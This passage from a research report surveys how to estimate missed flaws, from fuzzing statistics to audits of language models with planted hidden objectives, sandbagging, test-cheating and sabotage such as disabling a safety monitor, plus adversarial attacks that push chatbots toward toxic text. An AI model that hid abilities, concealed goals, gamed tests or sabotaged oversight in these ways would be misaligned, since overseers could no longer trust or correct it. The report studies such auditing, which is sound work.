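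Carlini and colleagues don't say how many bugs the fuzzers had already found in the same code, so we can't calculate a comparable minimum for the share of bugs the fuzzers missed. Suppose an AI system finds 100 new bugs in a program. The fuzzers missed at least 10% of the bugs if they had earlier found 900, but at least 50% if they had found only 100. Böhme and Falk report that by 2020 Google's fuzzers had found about 11,000 bugs in more than 160 open-source projects. Developers fix such bugs, so an AI system that searches the code today can't find them again. The FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs are also striking examples that Carlini and colleagues picked, so they aren't a representative sample of all bugs.

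The AI search is incomplete too, so even a full record of both searches would give only a minimum. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Part of that increase may come from a larger search rather than a better model, and the count doesn't separate the two. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model's practical gain in finding bugs was unclear, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. It found clearer evidence of progress in exploiting bugs, which is a separate skill.

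False alarms can also inflate the counts. Carlini and colleagues could check each reported memory error by running the program with a tool that detects such errors, and they found no false positives in FFmpeg. But according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), about 30% of the reports were false at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which used several models, though the rate fell after the company gave the models more information about its systems.

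Axios also reports that Mythos Preview found only one low-severity bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, along with several false positives and one issue that curl's developers considered insignificant. Curl may have had few bugs left, or the model may have missed them. Planting bugs in curl and repeating the search would help show which.

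## Estimating undiscovered bugs from a fuzzing campaign's own record

A tester with a new program has no list of its bugs to compare a fuzzer's finds with, but does have a record of how often each behaviour turned up. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed using this record to estimate what the fuzzer has not yet found, with formulas that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a partly surveyed forest.

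Testers have often had to rely on their own judgement. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable, so the company decided when to stop mostly from its staff's experience.

### Inputs as samples, behaviours as species

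In Böhme's model, each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and what the program does with the input is its species. The tester chooses what counts as a species, which could be taking a particular path through the program, running a particular line of code or crashing at a particular place.

A survey finds common species many times and misses many rare ones. Böhme's main hypothesis is that almost all the information about the unseen species lies in the rare species the survey did find, especially those seen only once or twice. In fuzzing, a path that a million inputs have followed reveals little about the paths that no input has followed.

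### The chance that the next input does something new

Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs, all drawn independently and in the same way, and each belongs to exactly one species. Pick one of them at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been a discovery only if no other input belonged to its species, so its species must appear exactly once in the record. If f₁ species appear exactly once, this is true of f₁ of the n inputs. The order of independent inputs doesn't matter, so the chance that the last input was a discovery is about f₁/n. The chance for the next input is almost the same, which gives the Good-Turing estimate:

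chance of a new species ≈ f₁/n

The same result follows from the probability of each species. If species i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of species seen exactly once among n inputs is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the nth input belongs to a species not seen in the first n − 1.

Suppose a fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs and found 400 paths, of which 30 appeared once and 10 appeared twice. The chance that the next input follows a new path is about 30/100,000, or 0.03%.

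Many fuzzers display the time since they last found something new, and a tester could base the estimate on that instead. In a campaign that Böhme ran on an image library, this estimate often changed several times a minute, by a factor of up to 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate changed far more smoothly.

A tester could apply the same formula to a language model, but the result would depend on how they grouped the replies. If 1,000 prompts produce 1,000 different replies and each wording counts as a species, the estimate is 100%. If the tester sorts the replies into a dozen broad topics, the estimate may be close to zero even though many kinds of harmful reply remain unseen. Böhme also requires that the same input always belong to the same species. For programs that behave randomly, he suggests treating the random choices as part of the input.

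### How many species remain

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of species from the number found so far, S, and the numbers seen once and twice, f₁ and f₂:

total ≈ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

In the invented campaign this is 400 + 30²/20 = 445, so the fuzzer has found about 90% of the paths. The 45 missing paths together account for only about 0.03% of inputs.

The formula follows from assuming that the rare species are all equally common. If each is expected to appear λ times in the record, the numbers of species seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The ratio of the last two gives λ = 2f₂/f₁, which is 2/3 here. The number never seen is then f₁/λ, or 45.

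Chao1 gives only a lower bound if some rare species are much rarer than others. The previous section's example had ten bugs, the first triggered by 1 input in 10 and each of the others ten times rarer than the one before. After a million inputs, the expected number of bugs seen once is 0.47 and the expected number seen twice is 0.19. With these averages, Chao1 gives 0.6 missing bugs, but about 4.3 are missing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new bug, 0.47 in a million, is almost exactly right. This chance is much easier to estimate than the number of missing bugs, because very rare bugs add to the number but hardly affect the chance.

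### What a campaign without errors can rule out

To bound the risk of an error, Böhme defines a species by both the path an input follows and whether the program crashes. If no input has crashed the program yet, every input that would crash it belongs to a species not yet seen. The next input is therefore no more likely to cause a crash than to belong to a new species. In the invented campaign, the residual risk is at most about 0.03%.

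After the fuzzer AFL had run on the image library for 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated bound was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, which lowered the estimated bound to 0.8 in a million. AFL found no crashes in a week.

If the inputs are independent, the ordinary confidence bound for a random sample without failures is usually tighter than the Good-Turing estimate. At 95% confidence, it is about 3/n, which in the invented campaign is 3 in 100,000, a tenth of the Good-Turing figure. Good-Turing is more useful as a measure of how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to exercise. It is also only an estimate, and it is zero if no species appears exactly once, which would be absurd as a bound on the risk.

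Both bounds apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that never produces a file above a certain size can't reveal a bug that needs a larger one, and most fuzzers don't vary the operating system or the date. The bounds also cover only errors the tester's tools can detect. A memory-error detector won't flag an input that gives an attacker extra privileges.

The calculation also doesn't account for severity. A bug that spoils one image counts the same as a bug that reveals a private key if equal shares of the fuzzer's inputs trigger them. Users or attackers may send very different inputs.

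### How far off the estimated risk is

Lee and Böhme (*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2025) tested the Good-Turing estimate on eight widely used programs. They switched off the fuzzer's coverage guidance so that it drew every input in the same way. To find the true chance of a discovery at a given moment, they ran as many further inputs as the fuzzer had already run and counted those that reached new code.

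The estimate was usually too high. Its average error was larger than the true value on seven of the eight programs, and 16 times the true value on one.

The main cause is that one input runs many blocks of code, whereas the derivation above assigned each input to a single species. Suppose the 100th input is the first to enter a rarely used part of the program and runs about 1,000 new blocks. The number of blocks seen once jumps by about 1,000, and f₁/n rises to about 10, which can't be a probability.

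Lee and Böhme therefore count inputs instead of blocks. They count each input that would have been a discovery, meaning that it reached at least one block no other input reached. In the example, the 100th input adds one to this count, not 1,000. After one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks had each been reached by only one input, but just 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When Lee and Böhme ran as many inputs again as in those 24 hours, 58 of the new inputs reached new code.

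This correction cut the average error to between 11% and 46% on four of the programs, although on another the error was still almost five times the true value. A tester who waits for the estimate to fall below a threshold can wait much longer without the correction. On the database program SQLite, the true chance of a discovery fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate did so after 7.2 minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after almost six hours.

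Neither estimate is close to the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains none. Lee and Böhme checked this on four programs in which the fuzzer found bugs within a day. The average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true risk for the Good-Turing estimate and 39 to 348 times for the corrected estimate. They describe the correction as an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude, but their averages give a factor of 3 to 20.

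### When the fuzzer learns from what it finds

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps saving new inputs to vary, so its early inputs no longer represent what it will try next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, ESEC/FSE 2021) found that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate the risk for such a fuzzer. If a tester stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the campaign might need to be orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level.

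This is probably partly because the fuzzer makes many variants of each new find. A path that has appeared once soon appears hundreds of times, so f₁ falls quickly even if much of the program remains unexplored. Human red teamers also return to what has worked, so records of their attempts would have the same problem.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz proposed two ways to allow for this. The Reset estimator counts only the species seen once since a recent point when the fuzzer saved a new input. The Mean Local estimator calculates a separate chance of discovery for each saved input and averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input.

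Lee and Böhme tested the Reset and Mean Local estimates on the same eight programs with coverage guidance switched on. The Reset estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average on a logarithmic scale. Their version of the formula divides the recent count by all the inputs in the campaign, which itself lowers the estimate. The Mean Local estimate was too high by a factor of about 70 on average. Counting inputs instead of blocks reduced that factor to about 33.

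An estimate that is too high wastes computing time, while one that is too low can lead a tester to stop before the program is safe enough. Mean Local is therefore the safer of the two, but an estimate 33 times too high gives only a rough idea of the risk.

Mean Local does badly when the fuzzer keeps saving new inputs that it hasn't yet varied, because the estimator has no data on these and assigns each a high chance of leading to a discovery. On the compression library zlib, its average error was more than 7,000 times the true value, and counting inputs instead of blocks made almost no difference.

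### How far off the estimated total is

In his 2018 paper, Böhme tested Chao1 on six programs, with ten campaigns of 100 hours each. The true total was unknown, so he used each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours in its place. He reported that after 12 hours the estimated total was within 10% of that figure on four of the six programs.

A 10% error in the estimated total can be a much larger percentage error in the number still missing. Böhme's averages allow a comparison between Chao1's estimate of the number of paths missing after six hours and the number the fuzzer later found.

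| Program | Found after 6 hours | Estimated missing | Found between 6 and 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 34 | 53 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 112 | 399 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 165 | 403 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 3,779 | 2,585 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 950 | 148 |
| wireshark | 427 | 9 | 29 |

On four programs, the fuzzer found 1.5 to 3.6 times as many further paths as estimated. It also exceeded the estimate on libxml2 after Böhme extended that program's campaigns to 800 hours, by which time it had found about 5,800 paths since the sixth hour. The estimate appears to have been too high only for ffmpeg, by a factor of about six.

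After six hours of fuzzing Wireshark, the estimated total number of paths was only about 4% below the number the fuzzer had found by 100 hours, but that shortfall equaled two thirds of the paths found between hours 6 and 100.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) tested seven estimators of how much code a fuzzer can reach. On five programs small enough for the fuzzer to reach all the code it could, six of the seven came within 15% of the truth on average after an initial period. Two simple ones, the jackknife estimators, did best. The first adds f₁ to the number found, and the second adds 2f₁ − f₂. In the invented campaign, they give 430 and 450 paths.

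On six larger programs, the fuzzer often reached more code than the estimated maximum. After a day on ffmpeg, it had reached 15,296 blocks of code, and the highest of the seven estimates of the total was 17,237. After a week, it had reached 22,555. On gif2png, a small image converter, all seven estimates after a day equaled the 486 blocks already reached, but the fuzzer then found 20 more.

Early estimates can also be far too high. After 15 minutes of fuzzing the image program JasPer, one estimate was 11,213 blocks. After a week the fuzzer had reached 4,584 blocks, and all seven estimates were within two blocks of that number.

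The fuzzer's changing behaviour can't explain all of this. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated campaigns in which the total was known, drawing blocks at random with fixed probabilities based on how often the real fuzzer had reached each one. The estimates were still almost uninformative about the total until the simulated campaign had run at least a tenth of the inputs needed to find everything. After that, they came within 3% of the total. A tester can't tell from the estimate alone whether a campaign has reached that stage.

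Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan two further tests in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. In one, they would generate large artificial programs that include code no input can reach, so that the true total is known. In the other, they would group the inputs from 32 real programs into time slices of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes, and estimate the total from each grouping. The choice of length is arbitrary, so an estimate that changes much with it is unreliable.

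### Comparing what two searchers found

Two searchers can use the number of flaws they both found to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use this method, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 20 of the flaws are on both lists. Team B found 20 of team A's 40 flaws, or half. If B was just as likely to find the flaws that A missed, it found half of all the flaws, so there are 30/0.5 = 60. In general,

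total ≈ A × B / (found by both)

The teams found 50 different flaws between them, so about ten remain. The estimated miss rates are 33% for team A, 50% for team B and 17% for the two together.

The assumption fails if some flaws are harder to find than others for both teams. Suppose there are also 40 flaws that neither team has the skills to find. The counts remain 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate remains 60, but the true total is 100.

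The estimate can be too low even when every flaw can be found. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each of two teams has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each team finds about 40 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, or 50 in total. The second team also finds about 80% of the first team's easy flaws and 20% of its hard ones, so they have about 32 + 2 = 34 in common. The estimate is 50 × 50/34, or about 74.

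Teams with different specialities have the opposite effect. If the flaws that are easy for one team are hard for the other, the teams find only about 16 of the same flaws, and the estimate rises to 156. A tester who doesn't know how the teams' strengths overlap therefore can't treat the estimate as a minimum or a maximum.

Three comparisons from the previous section show how large the error can be for software tools. Where the number of bugs found by both tools wasn't reported, the combined totals for all the tools still give a minimum for that number, and so a maximum for the estimate.

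| Searchers | Bugs found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Known bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution tool, LAVA-M | 16 and 27 | 2 | 216 | 2,265 |
| VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC, C programs | 964 and 939 | At least 896 | At most 1,010 | 1,173 |
| AFL++ and Honggfuzz, updated Magma | 40 and 28 | At least 25 | At most 45 | 127 |

On LAVA-M, the estimate was less than a tenth of the true number. It was also very sensitive to chance because the two tools found only two bugs in common, but even if they had shared just one, the estimate would have been only 432. The tools' finds overlapped about ten times as much as they would have by chance.

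The estimate from VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC was much closer, about 14% too low. But it implied that the two tools together had missed at most about three bugs, when they had missed at least 166. The tools use similar methods, so it isn't surprising that they failed on many of the same programs.

The error on Magma is less certain because some of its 127 bugs may be impossible to trigger. If half of them can be triggered, the estimate is at least 29% too low.

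## Language models in which a failure is known to exist

Complete methods can't handle large language models, and comparing two searches doesn't reveal the flaws that both missed. Researchers therefore measure what a search misses by using a positive control, a model already known to contain a failure. Some use brute force to find a prompt with a rare effect, then check whether an attack can find any prompt with the same effect. Others train a flaw into a model, as Zhou and colleagues did with small networks, and give the model to auditors without telling them what the flaw is.

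### Prompts found by brute force

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) first tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models. Each attack chose up to 30 tokens (words or word fragments) to try to make the model produce toxic text. On GPT-2, an early model without safety training, ARCA succeeded 67% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 84% when they came after. On Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies, ARCA succeeded only 6% and 8% of the time, and GBDA succeeded at most 1%.

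ARCA's low success rate on Vicuna could mean that the attack was too weak, rather than that Vicuna's training had made it safe. On LLaMA, a chat model without that training, ARCA succeeded 2% of the time when its tokens came before the question and 61% of the time when they came after.

Carlini and colleagues built tests that always have a solution. They put different sequences of tokens before pieces of text from Wikipedia and recorded how GPT-2 continued the text. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it would probably produce a closing bracket. They tried every sequence of a given length, or a million random ones if there were too many, and made the rarest continuation the target. An attack passes if it finds any sequence that makes GPT-2 produce the target. The target doesn't have to be toxic, because the test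 measures the attack and not the model.

Carlini and colleagues set the prevalence at one in a million, meaning about one random sequence in a million produces the target. Each attack could choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. The researchers also ran the attacks with more tokens than the test called for. The table shows the average share of tests that each attack passed.

| Tokens the attack could choose | ARCA | GBDA |
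|---|---|---|
| As many as in the test | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

With the original number of tokens, ARCA missed 89% of the known failures and GBDA missed 97%. At this prevalence, a million random sequences would include a solution about 63% of the time, and three million would include one 95% of the time. Random guessing on that scale would have beaten both attacks, but it takes so much computation that Carlini and colleagues built the tests only for GPT-2.

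These miss rates can't be used to correct the results for toxic text. ARCA succeeded on 84% of the toxic targets on GPT-2, and dividing that by its 11.1% pass rate would give an impossible 757%. The tests were evidently much harder for ARCA than the toxic targets. The tests still show that ARCA and GBDA can fail when a solution exists, so their failures on Vicuna were weak evidence of safety.

Carlini and colleagues then found more direct evidence that such models were vulnerable. They used PGD to alter the images given to three chatbots, two of them built on Vicuna. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, the attack made the chatbots produce the chosen toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better text attack could do the same to text-only models.

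GBDA dates from 2021 and ARCA from 2023, so their pass rates don't describe current attacks. But a tester can run any new attack on tests of this kind before treating the attack's failure to break a model as evidence that the model is safe.

### Auditors looking for a hidden objective

Brute force works for a single rare word, but many flaws are patterns across conversations, such as a habit of flattering users or a hidden political loyalty. To study such a flaw, researchers train it into a model, called a model organism. In these studies, the miss rate is the share of audits that fail to identify the flaw, rather than the share of failing inputs that a search overlooks.

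In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that rates a chatbot's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. The miss rate was 25%, but with only four teams, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%.

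Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but AI agents can. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, examining its internal activity and searching its training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

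If the runs were independent and the pooling always recognised a correct answer, four agents would have been enough to reach 43%. Anthropic pooled many, so probably either the agents tended to fail for the same reasons or the pooling discarded some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agent on this model, so either success rate could be lower on a model its developers had never seen.

Another of its agents held hundreds of conversations with models and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Its search didn't target any particular behaviour, so it produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. An agent given a specific behaviour to test for did better, writing tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

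### Which tools and access help

Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were crucial to finding the hidden objective. An auditor outside the company that built a model may have neither. A later article in Transformer Circuits Thread describes a tool that expresses a model's internal activity in words. Agents with this tool did better than the comparison agents on the same model, and could succeed without the training data.

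AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, which gave 56 models.

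The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of tool and target 16 times. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
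|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a partly written reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated red-teaming conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model generated a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35%. The agent often didn't use the techniques it had, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

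Access to the model's internals helped less than it had with the hidden objective. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five tools that use internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data.

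A tool can make an audit worse by producing false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating these false admissions. The red-teaming summaries helped the agent find some behaviours but distracted it from others. With the summaries, it found a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with ordinary chat alone, but it found the model's strong concern for animals in 37, down from 60.

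Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and still failed. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fit only the given test cases. A tool showed activity inside the model related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of checking for that kind of cheating.

The agent's miss rate depended as much on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model as on the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent missed 49% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. It missed 78% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. With the best tool overall, text completion with a helper, the agent missed only 13% in the easiest group. In the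 hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

In experiments on three families of models trained to keep a secret, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found that specialised techniques could raise an auditor's success rate.

### False alarms

AuditBench counts a run as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses is right, and every model it audits has a planted behaviour. It therefore measures how often an auditor misses a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a harmless model.

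*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. Each sandbagging model scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, which proved that it had the ability. The red team could also give the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team.

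The auditing team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This let it identify the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have got by flagging all five.

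The results also differed by type of access:

| Access | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and transcripts | Some went undetected | Odd habits caused false alarms |
| Internal activity, read by probes | Gave a correct warning for one model | Odd habits caused false alarms |
| Training on a correct answer to the test | Restored full performance in all of them | Sometimes improved performance too |

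Training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. If a model improves after seeing a correct answer, it may have been hiding the ability or may have just learned it. The difference may not matter to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do.

In an easier practice round, conversation was mostly enough, but the auditors still missed a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one auditing team across both rounds are too few to estimate general detection rates.

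An audit at Anthropic was much more successful, but the sabotaging models weren't trying to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. An automated agent tested these and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts per audit from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to judge the five models.

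The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. But with only three saboteurs tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate is even less certain, because only two harmless models were tested.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The two models' average scores didn't stand out either, because even the harmless models in this audit behaved oddly more often than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

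*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) pairs each of five flawed models with a control, which would make false alarms easier to measure. Both models are trained on the same user prompts, but the control's training answers are always harmless. An auditor who flags both models may be reacting to a side effect of the training instead of the flaw.

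### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because the training that creates them is narrow. Training on thousands of examples of one behaviour can leave traces that a flaw picked up gradually during ordinary training might not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents that asserted a false claim. Asking such a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the claim, because of quirks in the documents. The auditors in most of these studies also knew there was a flaw to find, which an auditor of a new model doesn't.

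But planted flaws may also be harder to find than accidental ones, because a red team can choose them to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues also note that they trained the underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch.

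Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily an auditor can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Frequency therefore could not explain any large difference in how easy the quirk was to find.

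One auditing tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time in models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained directly. The rate was 16.3% in new models that picked up the quirk by training on the first models' outputs, a process called distillation. It was 10.8% in models for which the researchers had worked the quirk into the original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

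The corresponding miss rates are 59%, 84% and 89%. An auditor who had found ten such quirks would infer a total of about 24 from the first miss rate and about 93 from the last. The measured miss rate therefore depends heavily on how the flaws were planted, even when the models show them equally often.

These results come from models with about a billion parameters and tools that read internal activity, so they may not apply to much larger models or to audits done through conversation. The tools also usually compared the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, and they did worse without one. An auditor looking for a natural flaw may not have such a version. The more realistic training did not always make a quirk harder to find, as the Italian-food preference was an exception with one of the other tools.

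Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score. Their written reasoning had also changed, scoring only 47% on a measure of how hard it was to distinguish from the original's. Some answered only yes or no even when asked to explain themselves, which made the hidden rule harder to discover.

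Wang and colleagues examined models from the Lottery study and found that the quirks were easier to read in models that had kept more of their original abilities. Szablewski and colleagues found that realistic training often hides a quirk better, but the two studies mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues made the training process more like ordinary training, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how closely the finished model resembled the original. A model can be realistic in one sense but not the other, so the two findings may be compatible.

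Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with a planted bias in their medical answers, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The effect of realism depended on the bias. Models biased by race showed more signs of the bias in their internal activity if they had better medical knowledge, while models biased by gender showed fewer if they had better chat quality. How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning was a much better predictor of whether an auditor would find it by conversation, with a correlation of 0.79. These are only correlations, but they suggest that no single correction would convert a miss rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

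### Concealment that researchers didn't plant

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses models that already had a failure, so the researchers did not have to plant one. Chinese developers train their models to withhold or misstate facts about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, which shows that they know at least some of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on such subjects and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers could include.

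The researchers asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times. Without any special technique, the smaller model's answers revealed 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it to be honest on unrelated subjects, its answers revealed 73%. The model may never have learned some of the remaining facts, so questioning it after the honesty training missed at most 27% of the facts it had learned. By the same reasoning, ordinary questioning missed between 64% and 74% of them.

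Some techniques that had worked on planted flaws also worked here, but others didn't. Text completion, the best tool in AuditBench, made both Qwen3 models reveal more facts. Having the model write the user's messages had done almost as well in AuditBench, but here it made the answers less honest. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, had helped human teams find the hidden objective in 2025. But Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that they helped reveal censored facts.

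The two best techniques that need no access to a model's internals also worked on three much larger Chinese models, though no technique in the study eliminated all false answers. From a pool of 960 questions, Casademunt and colleagues chose the 100 on which one of the Qwen3 models had been least accurate, and set ten aside for tuning. The miss rates therefore don't apply to sensitive questions in general.

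The researchers also knew which subjects to ask about, because the censorship was already public knowledge, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to discover the subject itself. The Qwen3 results therefore measure how much a model still conceals when an auditor knows what to ask about. They don't show how often an audit would discover a natural flaw that nobody suspected.

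## Rare failures that ordinary sampling misses

Some failures are easy to recognise but too rare to appear in an ordinary-sized test. A robot may fall once in 100,000 attempts, or a language model may give a harmful reply once in 10,000. Testers can make such failures more common during the test and correct for this afterwards, or they can extrapolate from the cases most likely to fail.

### Choosing where to test an agent

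Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of agent trained by trial and error in simulators. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over. After slightly fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once per 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester who ran 300,000 random episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

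The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the track or starting pose, how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures recorded earlier in training, when the agent was worse. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

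They also used the predictor to estimate the failure rate, and counted an estimate as reliable if it had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. The table shows how many episodes each task took. The figures for finding one failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
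| Find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor helped much less with estimating the failure rate, because an estimate requires samples of every common kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure. The time savings were also smaller. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing and about 76 minutes with the predictor, including the time to train it, which made up most of the 76 minutes.

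The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same conditions as its earlier versions. If an agent develops a new kind of failure late in training, the predictor may underestimate the risk in the conditions that cause it. A simpler search, which reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training, relied on the same assumption and failed for one of five humanoid agents, which no longer fell from any of those poses. For the median agent, the search needed about 10,000 episodes to find a fall.

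### Importance sampling

An agent tested mostly in dangerous conditions will fail more often than it would in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ fail(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of tests, fail(x) is 1 if the agent fails in condition x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of that condition in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

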